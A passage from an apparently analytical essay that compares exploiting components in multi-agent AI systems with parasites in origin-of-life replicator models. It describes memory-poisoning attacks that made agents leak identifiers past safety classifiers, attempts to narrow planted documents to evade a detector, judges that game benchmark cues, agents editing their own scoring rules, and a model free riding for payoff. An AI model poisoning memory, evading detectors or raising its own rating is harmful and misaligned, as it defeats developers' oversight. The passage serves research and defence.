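| A random step | 16.40% | 5.75% | 25.69% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | 31.99% | 18.97% | 63.58% |
| CHIEF, which builds a graph of causes | 39.78% | 24.14% | not tested |
| ReCast | 45.43% | 33.33% | 91.42% |

ReCast was the most accurate method in the comparison, but it still failed to identify the faulty step in most Who&When runs. It beat CHIEF by about five of the 58 runs from the hand-built team. The general-purpose models tested were fairly small or cheap, so stronger models might do better.

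The 91.42% on *Who&When Pro* may partly reflect inserted errors that are easy to recognise from their wording. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them was nearly saturated. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step without seeing the others. It found the error in 100% of runs from one of the benchmark's agent programs and 95.2% from another, so a high score on those runs doesn't require checking a step against the rest of the run. They did not test ReCast, which may or may not rely on the same clues.

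Xu and Gao compared inserted errors with natural ones on AFTraj, another benchmark. A similar classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Results on natural failures are therefore a better guide to how a method would work in an ordinary system.

A judge that can run code has more evidence than one that only reads the log. AutoTriage, the system in *Verifying the Verifiers*, decides whether a software task failed because of the agent or because of a defect in the task. Its best version, which ran code and tests in an isolated environment, agreed with human labels at 0.833 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human annotators agreed with each other at 0.929. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to the task.

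Failure attribution covers only part of what a developer needs to know about exploitation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several plausible causes, so there may be no single cause to find. The benchmarks also contain only failed runs, as *CatchBench* (2026) points out about *Who&When Pro*, so a tool that wastes money while the tasks still succeed would never appear in them.

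### Faults in memory that look like faults in the model

An attribution method can also examine the wrong part of the system. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, planted documents in the shared memory of three agents that wrote business reports. Each document read like ordinary company policy but led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers they were supposed to leave out. The researchers applied three attribution methods from Who&When to 64 cases in which a planted document had caused the agents to include these identifiers.

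| How the method read the log | Blamed memory | Blamed the model | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| By binary search | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

The abstract's claim that the attribution system identified the model as the cause of all 64 failures is therefore true of one of the three methods. The methods were designed to identify an agent and a step, not to choose between a model and its memory. Still, none of them did well, and a developer who trusted the binary search would retrain the model and leave the document in place.

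The abstract also reports that four safety classifiers made no detections at 510 checkpoints. The detailed results show this only for AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, and they give 508 checkpoints for AprielGuard. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports, while WildGuard flagged 30% of them and 14% of the documents when they entered the memory. AprielGuard's failure is the most striking because its developers had trained it to recognise poisoned memories.

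Ahad and colleagues argue that examining the model can't distinguish between these causes, because a misaligned model with a clean memory could produce the same logs. However, in 59 of 65 cases the agent's written reasoning cited the planted document. The document looked like genuine policy, so a reader had no obvious reason to doubt it.

Deleting the document separates the two explanations, since the violations should stop if the memory caused them. The researchers' test removes one memory entry at a time, starting with those the system retrieves most often, and reruns the agents several times after each removal. It found the planted entry in 21 of 24 attacks where the violation could be reproduced. It raised no false alarms in 14 harmless cases, but a sample that small is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 19%.

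In the three attacks the test missed, one model kept producing patient identifiers after the deletion, apparently because earlier reports had already filled the memory with clinical vocabulary. The test can also miss harm that is spread over several entries, for the same reason that removing one part at a time overlooks backups.

### False alarms about useful components

Checkers, backups and exploratory agents can look costly and idle until they are needed. Suppose a backup search tool costs $0.02 per task because the model reads its description every time. The main tool is unavailable in one task in 200, and the backup then makes it possible to complete 90% of those tasks, each worth $10.

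A developer can test the backup by switching off the main tool instead of waiting for an outage. But outages are much rarer in real use than in such a test, so the developer has to weight the result by how often they occur in real use.

| Test of the backup | Apparent value per task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, no outage | −$0.02 |
| Only tasks with the main tool switched off | +$8.98 |
| Weighted, one outage in 200 tasks | +$0.025 |
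| Weighted, one outage in 1,000 tasks | −$0.011 |

The verdict on the backup changes at about one outage in 450 tasks. Fifty deliberate outages would give a good estimate of how often the backup works, but only long-term records can show how often the system needs it. A checker needs a similar test, in which the developer inserts known errors into drafts and counts how many it catches. As with *Who&When Pro*, the inserted errors need to resemble natural ones, or the test will overstate the checker's accuracy.

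Exploratory agents need a longer test because their benefits may come in later tasks. For example, an agent might spend $0.10 per task looking for better sources and find one every hundred tasks. If each discovery saves $0.05 on each of the next 1,000 tasks, the agent saves $50 for every $10 it spends. A removal test that clears the memory after each task would record only the spending.

### When the detector decides which components survive

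A system that uses a detector to decide which components to keep can select for exploitation that stays below the detector's threshold, even without any attempt to hide it. In the cost example, suppose the system checks each component over 42 new runs and deletes any that raises the average cost by at least three standard errors. A component that adds 18.6% to the cost has about a 50% chance of surviving each check, and one that adds 9% has about a 94% chance. After five checks, about 3% of the first kind and 73% of the second remain.

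Picking the component that scores best in noisy removal tests also tends to overstate its value. If a developer tests 20 components that add nothing, with a standard error of $0.10 per task, the best of them will appear to add about $0.19 per task on average by chance. Retesting that component on new tasks removes this bias, whereas repeating the original tasks may still favour components that happen to suit them.

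Detectors can also go wrong in this way. In one agent program in *Who&When Pro*, the written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error. Xu and Gao trained four judges on runs from this program, using two small Qwen models, and all four found at least 99.7% of the errors. GPT-4.1, without such training, found 58.8%. The researchers then left the error unchanged but added relevant reasoning after it. The trained judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by about 4, so choosing a judge by its benchmark score would have meant choosing one of the least reliable.

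Some measures are harder to evade because evading them also removes the gain. Ahad and colleagues noticed that every kind of query the agents made retrieved the planted documents, whereas no harmless document in their tests came up for more than one kind. They tried 25 ways of narrowing the planted documents to evade a detector based on this difference. Eleven worked, but the narrowed documents no longer affected the reports. Several narrow documents, each aimed at one agent, could still get past the detector. A useful document that every agent needs, such as a style guide, would probably set it off, so the system should run a removal test before deleting anything.

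Components must also not be able to change the detector's records or thresholds. Eurisko's rules could edit its safeguards, so selection would have favoured any rule that disabled them. Developers can also reserve some removal tests for audits, which further limits selection for components that merely do well on the detector's measure. If the audit results are never used to rank or train components, a growing gap between them and the usual measure is a sign that selection has started to favour components that do well on the measure over those that improve the system score.

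## Parasites in models of early replicators

Selection can favour exploitation in much simpler systems than teams of language models. Biologists who study the origin of life model replicators, which are things that get copied and whose features affect how often they are copied. In these models, hosts copy other replicators, while parasites get copied but do not help with the copying. Parasites usually destroy a well-mixed population, but hosts can survive if space or compartments keep the population from mixing completely.

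### Why a molecule that copies others is vulnerable

RNA is a chain of building blocks called nucleotides, whose order stores information. Some RNA chains, called ribozymes, also fold into shapes that speed up chemical reactions. Many researchers think early life depended on ribozymes. A ribozyme that copies RNA uses other, unfolded RNA molecules as templates.

The ribozyme therefore copies any template it meets, even one that cannot copy anything in return. According to *Primitive Compartmentalization for the Sustainable Replication of Genetic Molecules*, most copying errors destroy a molecule's ability to copy others but leave it usable as a template. Such a molecule can lose much of its sequence without becoming a worse template, and shorter chains usually take less time to copy.

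### Hosts and parasites in a well-mixed solution

Let *x* be the concentration of hosts and *y* the concentration of parasites. In a well-mixed solution, any two molecules can meet. Hosts copy each other at rate *k* and parasites at rate *p*, and both kinds of molecule break down or wash away at rate *d*:

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*² − *dx*

d*y*/d*t* = *pxy* − *dy*.

Growth per molecule is *kx* − *d* for hosts and *px* − *d* for parasites. The ratio *y*/*x* grows at the difference between them, in which the losses cancel:

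growth rate of *y*/*x* = (*p* − *k*)*x*.

If hosts copy a parasite faster than they copy each other, the ratio of parasites to hosts will therefore rise, however rare the parasite is at first. Suppose *k* = 1, *p* = 1.2 and *x* stays at 0.5. The ratio then grows exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, doubling about every 7 units. Starting from one parasite per thousand hosts, parasites become as numerous as hosts after about 69 units.

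The parasites do no harm so far, because *y* does not appear in the hosts' equation. They harm hosts by competing with them, for example over nucleotides. *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* (Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson, 2017) models this competition by multiplying both copying rates by a factor that shrinks as the population uses up its resources. In a simplified version, the factor is 1 − *x* − *y*. With *d* = 0.1 and the same copying rates as before, hosts without parasites settle at a concentration of about 0.89. If they fall below about 0.11, they die out, because they meet too rarely to replace their losses. Parasites raise this minimum by using up nucleotides, and while *y* is above about 0.37, hosts decline whatever their concentration.

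As hosts decline, the parasites' relative gain slows. At *x* = 0.05, the ratio takes at least 69 units of time to double instead of 7. The hosts still die out because they are already too rare to sustain themselves. The parasites then disappear because nothing is left to copy them. The two cannot settle into a steady mixture in this model, because whenever hosts exactly replace their losses, parasites still grow by 2% per unit of time.

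### Hypercycles

Early replicators had another problem, which the chemist Manfred Eigen described in 1971. If each nucleotide has a chance *u* of being miscopied, and the correct sequence multiplies σ times as fast as its mutants, selection can preserve the sequence only if its length is below about

ln σ / *u*.

With an error rate of 1% and σ = 10, the limit is about 230 nucleotides, which is probably too short to encode an accurate copying system. Several short molecules could together store more information, but if each multiplies independently, the fastest displaces the others.

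In the late 1970s, Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed the hypercycle, a ring of replicators in which each helps to copy the next and the last helps to copy the first. For molecule *i*,

d*x*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *x*<sub>i</sub> × (*k*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i−1</sub> − φ),

where φ is the dilution that keeps the total concentration constant. Each member needs the one before it, so the fastest can't simply replace the rest.

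The biologist John Maynard Smith pointed out in 1979 that this does not protect the ring from parasites. A mutation that helps molecule 2 attract more help from molecule 1 increases the mutant's numbers, but one that makes it better at helping molecule 3 does not directly do so. Suppose a mutant of molecule 2 attracts more help but gives none. The mutant and the original both depend on molecule 1, so the ratio of mutant to original grows at (*p* − *k*<sub>2</sub>)*x*<sub>1</sub>, which is the invasion equation again. Once the mutant has displaced the original, molecule 3 gets no help and the ring breaks. A simulated ring of two ribozymes in *Biomathematical enzyme kinetics model of prebiotic autocatalytic RNA networks* collapsed in much the same way when a parasite outcompeted both members.

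### Survival through spatial patterns

In 1991, Maarten Boerlijst and Paulien Hogeweg simulated hypercycles on a grid where molecules interacted only with their neighbours. Hypercycles with enough members formed rotating spirals. New copies moved outwards, so the molecules near the centre of a spiral were the ancestors of those in its arms. A parasite that arose in an arm moved outwards too and eventually disappeared at the edge, even though it multiplied faster than the molecule it competed with. A parasite at the centre could still destroy the spiral.

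The invasion equation assumes that every parasite meets hosts at their average concentration. On a grid, a successful parasite soon has mostly other parasites as neighbours, so its local value of *x* falls while hosts continue to spread elsewhere.

Parasites can benefit their hosts in the long run. In the spatial model that Colizzi and Hogeweg (2016) describe in *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation*, strong parasites indirectly improved the evolution of replication. When copying took longer, parasites evolved into poorer templates and so became less harmful.

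### How selection among groups can outweigh selection within them

Eörs Szathmáry and László Demeter proposed a different solution in 1987, the stochastic corrector model. *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection* explains that in this model, small groups of replicators grow inside compartments. When a group reaches a fixed size, its compartment divides and the molecules go to the two halves at random, so some new compartments get a better mixture than their parent had. If these compartments reproduce faster, they can make up for what hosts lose to parasites inside every compartment.

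In a hypothetical example, two compartments hold ten molecules each. In one round, each host leaves as many copies as there were hosts in its compartment, and each parasite leaves 1.2 times as many as a host in the same compartment.

| | Before: hosts, parasites | After: hosts, parasites | Share of hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartment A | 8, 2 | 64, 19.2 | 80% → 77% |
| Compartment B | 2, 8 | 4, 19.2 | 20% → 17% |
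| A and B together | 10, 10 | 68, 38.4 | 50% → 64% |
| The same molecules, divided evenly | 10, 10 | 50, 60 | 50% → 45% |

The hosts' share of the molecules falls within each compartment but rises overall, because compartment A produces far more molecules than B. If each compartment instead begins with five hosts and five parasites, neither produces more than the other, and the parasites' overall share rises.

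Selection among groups therefore needs groups that differ. In this model, if each compartment receives *n* molecules at random and the overall share of hosts is *h*, that share tends to rise when

*n* < [*k*(1 − *h*) + *ph*] / [(*p* − *k*)*h*].

With *k* = 1, *p* = 1.2 and *h* = 0.5, hosts gain if compartments begin with fewer than 11 molecules. If hosts copy parasites ten times as fast as they copy each other, the limit falls to about 1.2, so hosts gain only if each compartment begins with one molecule. Blokhuis, Lacoste and colleagues (2018), in *Selection dynamics in transient compartmentalization*, likewise identify the parasites' relative growth and the size of the compartments as the two key quantities.

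### Copying RNA in test tubes and droplets

In the late 1960s, Sol Spiegelman repeatedly transferred RNA from a virus called Qβ into fresh test tubes containing nucleotides and the virus's replicase, the enzyme that copies its RNA. The RNA became much shorter and eventually multiplied 15 times as fast as its ancestor, as *Protein engineering* recounts. Because Spiegelman supplied the replicase, the RNA could lose the replicase gene and still be copied.

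Matsumura, Kun and colleagues (2016), in *Transient compartmentalization of RNA replicators prevents extinction due to parasites*, used the same enzyme to test whether temporary compartments could preserve a useful molecule. Their replicator contained a ribozyme that cut another RNA and released an orange glow. A green dye showed how much RNA each droplet contained. Each round lasted three hours, after which the researchers pooled the RNA and used a small sample to start the next round. They compared three conditions:

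- In an ordinary solution, the ribozyme disappeared by round 4 as shorter, faster-copying RNAs took over.
- In about a million droplets, all pooled after each round, it had essentially disappeared by round 7. The share of RNA-containing droplets with an active ribozyme fell from over 87% to under 0.05% by round 9.
- When the researchers pooled only the droplets that glowed orange, more than 86% of RNA-containing droplets still had an active ribozyme in round 9.

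Droplets alone only delayed the loss because the ribozyme played no part in copying. A droplet full of parasites could produce as much RNA as one with ribozymes, so groups with more ribozymes had no advantage until the researchers selected them. The experiment shows that selection among groups can preserve a function, but the researchers imposed that selection.

The ribozyme did better when droplets began with fewer molecules, as the theory predicts. In round 9, it made up 28% of the RNA when droplets began with an average of 6.9 molecules, and 83% when they began with 0.6. In another test, the researchers started with about four parasites per ribozyme, and the parasites multiplied 1.46 times as fast. Selection raised the ribozyme's share from 19% to 92% in three rounds.

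Some parasites remained even with selection. In a model that closely fitted the results, the parasite that took over without selection multiplied 1.60 times as fast as the ribozyme, while the most common parasite under selection multiplied only 1.18 times as fast. Faster parasites left too little ribozyme in their droplets, so the sorter discarded those droplets.

Droplets alone are enough when hosts make their own replicase. In *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system*, Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues (2016) used a host RNA of about 2,000 nucleotides that carried the gene for the main part of the Qβ replicase, in a solution that contained everything else needed to make the enzyme. Parasites of about 220 nucleotides arose spontaneously from the host, probably when errors joined distant parts of its sequence and left out the gene.

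Every five hours, the researchers diluted the mixture fivefold with fresh solution. Parasites appeared within 5 to 10 hours both in an ordinary solution and in droplets with a radius of about one micrometre, and became about 100 times as common as hosts. In the ordinary solution, host and parasite RNA then declined until they were undetectable, and neither reappeared in five more rounds. In the droplets, both declined but recovered after 45 hours, and their numbers continued to rise and fall.

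The recovery is possible because scarce hosts often end up in droplets without parasites. If droplets contain an average of 0.25 parasites each, about 78% of hosts are in a droplet with no parasites. A small droplet also keeps the replicase close to the RNA that produced it. In an ordinary solution, the enzyme would be too dilute to work well. *Darwinian Evolution of Self-Replicating DNA in a Synthetic Protocell* suggests that parasites also caused the extinction of self-copying DNA outside compartments.

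### Diversification and extinction

Hosts in the droplets also evolved resistance. When mixed with 100 times as much parasite RNA, the original host barely multiplied, but a host from the end of Bansho and colleagues' experiment produced about as much RNA as the parasite did. The change was mostly in the replicase. Purified replicase from the evolved host did not detectably copy the parasite.

In *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, the same research group (Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to 120 rounds, or 600 hours. They report that two more kinds of parasite appeared, about 1,000 and 500 nucleotides long. To test whether hosts and parasites were adapting to each other, they put equal amounts of one host and one parasite together for three hours.

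| Host | Parasite | Parasite multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Short, from round 13 | about 200 |
| From round 99 | Short, from round 13 | almost nothing |
| From round 99 | Long, from round 99 | about 20 |
| From round 115 | Long, from round 99 | less than 2 |
| From round 115 | Medium, from round 115 | about 20 |

Each new host resisted an earlier parasite, and a new parasite then overcame that resistance. The newer parasites were longer than the originals, even though length slows copying. They had kept part of a site the replicase recognises, and the short parasite lacked that part. Furubayashi and colleagues think hosts had evolved to rely more on this site, so parasites needed it too.

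*Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi, 2022) describes an RNA population that contained three host lineages and two parasite lineages after 240 rounds of replication. All five had coexisted fairly stably for about the last 50 rounds, and one host's replicase could copy all of them. When the researchers started a new population with one representative of each lineage, one host soon disappeared, but the other four lineages survived for at least 22 rounds.

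In simulations, removing one of the four survivors tended to eliminate another, even when the one removed was a parasite. For example, one parasite mainly held back a particular host, which displaced another host when the parasite was removed. The researchers could test only one removal properly in the laboratory, because the other RNAs soon reappeared when removed. In that test, removing the host whose replicase copied all five lineages eliminated the parasite that depended on it, as predicted.

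Two further runs, started with material from about a third of the way through the main run, also produced several coexisting lineages. This shows that diversification was repeatable from that point, but not whether it was repeatable from the original molecule. In separate simulations reported in *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity*, a host and a parasite could persist together under a wider range of conditions than two hosts could.

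A newer experiment had a very different result. Yukawa and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system*, ran a similar system for 5,000 hours (1,600 generations) in an automated reactor that diluted the droplets more often. The RNA lost diversity and frequently went extinct in the later stages. Tests of individual RNAs suggested that frequent dilution reduced diversity because it left less time for copying. The extinctions seem to have followed the appearance of highly competitive parasites and the spread of hosts that copied poorly.

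AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) emphasizes mixing more, since the reactor stirred the droplets continuously. Both explanations are plausible. More mixing makes droplets more alike, which weakens selection among them. *compositional memory matters for early molecular systems* (2026) instead models droplets that mix only partly and keep some of their differences from one round to the next. Whatever the cause, the reactor experiment shows that compartments do not guarantee survival, and that evolving with parasites does not always produce diversity.

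### Programs that copy programs

Computer simulations let researchers follow every step of the copying. The ecologist Thomas Ray published the best-known early example, Tierra, in 1991. He started with an 80-instruction program that copied itself in shared memory, with occasional random errors. Its descendants included 45-instruction parasites that had lost the copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Resistant hosts evolved next, then programs that captured processor time from the parasites and used it to copy themselves.

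A Tierra program normally copies itself. In Stringmol, a later system, programs copy other programs, which is closer to how a replicase works. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) describes each program as a string of symbols, some of which are instructions. When two strings bind, one runs its code on the other, and copying happens step by step. Stringmol has no set task or score, so a string succeeds only by getting other strings to copy it.

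Earlier well-mixed versions of Stringmol quickly died out because of parasites. The 2021 study placed 100 copies of a hand-written 65-symbol replicator on a grid of 12,500 cells, where strings could bind only to their neighbours. Of 20 runs, 12 went extinct and 8 survived past two million time steps. Short parasites appeared almost immediately. In the surviving runs, hosts spread in waves into empty space and parasites followed them.

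The hosts then evolved several defences, which the researchers traced in detail in one run:

1. Hosts began to rewrite their own code before copying their partner. This slowed all copying by a similar amount, so being short brought less of an advantage. If a host normally takes 60 steps to copy and a parasite 20, the parasite is three times as fast. Adding 60 steps to both reduces this to 1.5 times.
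2. Hosts began to hand control to their partner partway through and continue only if the partner handed it back. Parasites without the necessary code could no longer get copied, and the attempt kept them occupied for a while.
3. New parasites inherited this code from the hosts they had mutated from, and hosts added further checks. By step 1,500,000, only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic.
4. With so few parasites left, the defences brought little benefit. Hosts lost them, and parasites returned.

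The evidence for the slowing defence is mixed. In the published examples from this run, the original host took 230 steps to copy another host and 188 to copy a parasite, so parasites were copied 1.22 times as fast. For the first host that rewrote itself, the figures were 183 and 129 steps, so parasites were copied 1.42 times as fast. The defence may still have helped, since the parasites' advantage could have been larger without it.

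Across the eight surviving runs, population size and the number of different strings generally increased, and in the later stages programs mostly became longer and reactions slower. Hickinbotham and colleagues conclude that parasites drove this increase in complexity. The checks are good evidence for this, because they blocked parasites and disappeared when parasites became rare. However, the study had no comparison runs without parasites, and the 12 extinct runs show that parasites destroyed populations more often than they made them more complex. Short two-member hypercycles, in which each string copied the other but neither could copy itself, also came to dominate some runs.

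New parasites in Stringmol almost always came from mutated hosts. In the RNA experiments, the short parasites formed a lasting lineage of their own, while longer ones arose from evolved hosts. Removing every existing parasite would therefore have protected either system only temporarily.

### Are parasites inevitable?

Koonin and colleagues argue that parasites always emerge in a simple replicator system and that hosts can never permanently get rid of them. In their thought experiment, a replicator contains the code for a replicase and a signal by which the replicase recognises what to copy. The signal is usually much shorter than the code. If an error deletes part of the code but leaves the signal intact, the replicase still copies the result, and does so faster because it is shorter.

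A replicator could prevent this by making its entire code part of the signal, so that any deletion would also stop the copying. But such strict recognition puts the replicator at a disadvantage when there are no parasites, so less strict variants will displace it. These variants are again vulnerable to parasites.

The paper's equations show how expensive a defence can be. Let *q* be how many times as fast as hosts the parasite multiplies, *e* the strength of the defence and α its relative cost to the host. Assuming that both break down at similar rates, the defence keeps a new parasite out only if

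(1 + *e*) / (1 + α*e*) > *q*.

The left side stays below 1/α however strong the defence is. A host facing a parasite with *q* = 10 can therefore protect itself only if α is below 0.1. If α is 0.05, the defence needs a strength of more than 18, which slows the host's copying to about 53% of its normal rate. Without parasites, a population would multiply faster if it dropped the defence.

That last step needs an additional assumption. In a well-mixed solution, a mutant replicase that is faster because it has no defence copies every molecule faster, including those that still carry the defence. The mutant gains an advantage over them only if it is also a better template, for instance because it is shorter, or if compartments keep its replicase nearby. The equations do not test this because they include only one kind of host.

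The argument also relies on the assumptions that the signal and the code can separate, that shorter molecules copy faster, that resources are limited, and that small mutations can gradually loosen a strict signal. These assumptions fit the RNA experiments well. They also fit observations in nature, where almost all cellular organisms carry genetic parasites, except some bacteria that live inside other organisms and have very reduced genomes.

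Koonin and colleagues also appeal to thermodynamics, since erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, so every defence must use some. Eric van Nimwegen, who reviewed the paper, accepted the evolutionary argument but thought the thermodynamics irrelevant, because replicators constantly use energy anyway. He noted that the bacterium *E. coli* makes only about one error per thousand copies of its genome, which suggests that replicators have enough energy for high accuracy. Koonin and colleagues replied that limited energy still constrains evolution, but they replaced "thermodynamic" with "evolutionary" in the title. Van Nimwegen's objection seems right to me because, as the paper acknowledges, real systems use many orders of magnitude more energy than the minimum.

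Van Nimwegen also questioned whether the argument covers every possible replicator. For example, fully protected hosts might coexist indefinitely with poorly protected mutants, whose parasites would keep the defence worthwhile. Koonin and colleagues saw no evidence that such a system was plausible, and said they had not claimed a mathematical proof. Parasites would persist somewhere in the population even in van Nimwegen's example, so it is a stronger challenge to the claim that no host can stay fully protected than to the claim that parasites will persist.

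## Where the comparison with evolution holds and where it fails

The argument that parasites are inevitable applies only to things that multiply. Most parts of an agent system don't multiply, and those that do often change because someone redesigns them. Models of early replicators therefore describe some exploiting components well and others hardly at all. This affects how to remove such components, since deleting one is enough only if nothing will produce it again.

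### What evolution requires

*The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) discusses how far AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (1970). Individuals have to vary, the variation has to affect how well they survive and reproduce, and their offspring have to inherit it. For a component, this means that it is copied, its copies keep its particular features, and those features affect how often it is copied.

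| Case | Does anything copy it? | Do copies inherit differences? | Do the differences affect copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of agents | No | No | No |
| A memory entry that leads agents to write similar ones | Yes | Mostly | Yes, through retrieval |
| A library of tools or prompts kept by use | Only if someone makes new versions | Only in that case | Otherwise they affect only survival |
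| Agents that rewrite their own scaffold | Only if the system keeps several versions | Yes | Yes, if scores decide which versions to copy |

Free riding and overuse of resources can occur without evolution. The research system in the battery-recycling example starts each run with the same orchestrator, workers and checker, and a worker that wastes search calls doesn't leave more workers like itself. Training can make idle replies more common, as it did with ReMA's reasoning agent, but it does so by adjusting the model, not by copying successful agents.

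A misleading memory entry is the closest match to the parasites in the replicator models. Like an RNA molecule that cannot copy anything, it multiplies because something else copies it. The copying is inexact, however, because an agent writes a new account instead of duplicating the old one. If each retelling has an 80% chance of keeping the misleading claim, about a third of the accounts still contain it after five retellings.

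A library of tools meets fewer of the conditions. If developers start with 50 tools and drop the least used one every month, some tools last longer than others, but the library never gains a new one. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* describes a model in which units that never reproduce can still evolve by changing their surroundings. A tool might similarly change its surroundings where past use influences which tools a model sees, as with apps in ChatGPT. The library begins to evolve in the ordinary sense once a model writes new tools or prompts by rewriting the most used ones.

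Not all agents that edit their own scaffold evolve. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a software problem. Because there is only one agent, this is learning rather than evolution. The Darwin Gödel Machine, described below, keeps a growing collection of agents and makes modified copies of the better ones, so it meets all three conditions for evolution. Hayek also met them, because its wealthy agents created mutated copies of themselves.

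Developers could check for these conditions before they deploy a system. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing copying, inheritance, variation, selection and access to outside resources such as browsers and cloud computing. They apply the assessment to everything around the model, including prompts, memories and tools, and would require developers of high-impact systems to record which earlier version each version came from.

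### Changes by design, deletion and attack

Computers normally copy files exactly, so agent systems need another source of variation, usually a developer or a model that rewrites the component. Rewriting can change a whole prompt in one step, and a developer can copy an instruction from one agent into an unrelated one. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection explains less as such large, deliberate changes become more common and lines of descent merge. But Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026) that the same features could make AI evolve much faster than organisms.

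Faster change is only an improvement if the designer aims at the right thing. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, show this with a model in which action A succeeds with probability *p* in each generation and action B succeeds otherwise. A lineage grows fastest if a share *p* of its members choose A. If the share is *f* instead, the growth it loses per generation is

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)],

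which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again.

Lo and Zhao compare three ways for such a population to adapt. Selection can favour members that inherited a better behaviour. Members can also pass on what they learn, or generate several variants of themselves and keep the one an evaluator rates highest. Generating variants is fastest if learning works well enough, and more variants make it faster still. But if *p* is 0.7 and the evaluator rates 0.5 highest, the lineage moves towards 0.5, where it ends each generation about 8% smaller than it could have been, and testing more variants only brings it there sooner.

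Selection on actual outcomes can eventually correct the error in this model, but perhaps slowly. In an agent system, the evaluator corresponds to the selection signal, and the system score corresponds to the actual outcomes. A model that rewrites search tools to earn more citations could therefore produce a harmful tool sooner than random changes would.

Developers can also intervene in ways that have no equivalent in a test tube, such as deleting or correcting every copy of a harmful memory entry at once, provided they know which entries are copies. Removing a bad tool from a fixed library is permanent, whereas if parasites had been removed from the RNA and Stringmol experiments, the hosts would soon have produced new ones. To get rid of a rule that agents inferred from stored records, developers may have to delete the records too.

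An outsider can write a component that does harm from the start. The three planted records in *MemMorph* redirected agents without multiplying or improving over generations. Zha and Wang's self-copying text did multiply, but it did not need to vary. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution for the same reason. An epidemic model, based on how many other agents each infected agent infects, describes such text better than a model of evolving parasites.

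Exploitation can also be a tactic. In this economic form of parasitism, an agent that can reason about payoffs may take more than its share because this serves some goal, and stop when it no longer does. The behaviour of o1-mini was closer to this form when it worked out that free riding gave the highest payoff. In evolutionary parasitism, a harmful feature persists because it leads to more copying, whatever anyone intends. An example is a misleading memory entry that spreads through retrieval.

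Inherited habits and reasoned tactics respond differently to a change in incentives. If developers start charging for search calls, an agent that knows the price can make fewer calls in its next run. An inherited habit becomes rarer only as copies with other habits replace the copies that have it, which may take many rounds. Deleting every copy that has the habit can eliminate it, but a reasoning agent can work out the same tactic again if the incentives remain the same.

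### Scoring whole agents or their parts

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that evolves coding agents by having them edit their own code. It starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high benchmark scores and few existing children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
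3. The system tests the new agent, first on ten tasks and then on more if it does well.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the agents' success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language models inside the agents did not change, so the gains came from features such as better editing tools. A version that always built on the latest agent did worse, as did one in which the original agent made all the changes.

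The system copies an editing tool inside one of these agents only when it copies the whole agent. Looking useful doesn't help the tool spread, because only the agent's results count. If the system scores parts separately, a tool can spread by looking useful even if it doesn't improve those results.

Suppose two versions of a search component start out equally common. With the plain version, a system scores $6.00 per task and the component receives 5 citations per answer. With the quotable version, the system scores $5.40 and the component receives 8 citations. In each round, the developers copy each version in proportion to one of these two measures.

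| What the developers copy | Share of quotable version after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole systems, by score | 47% | 37% | 26% |
| Search components, by citations | 62% | 91% | 99% |

Scoring whole systems reverses the direction of selection. Selection is also slower in this example, because the component affects the system score less than it affects citations.

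Whole-agent scores can miss wasteful or harmful parts. The Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmarks count solved tasks, so a part that wastes tokens without causing failures doesn't lower its agent's score. A harmful part can also spread alongside a useful one, which biologists call hitchhiking. If an agent gains an editor that raises success by 6 points and a redundant check that lowers it by 2, it is still 4 points better than its parent, and its descendants inherit both. The check's effect would also be too small to detect in the first ten tasks, where the standard error is about 16 points at a success rate of 50%.

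The agents cannot edit the rules that choose parents and maintain the archive, much as Eurisko's heuristics could not edit the protected code that Lenat eventually added. Hyperagents and Gödel Agent have looser limits, since they can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). If the editable code included the scoring rule, an agent could raise its own rating as H59 did.

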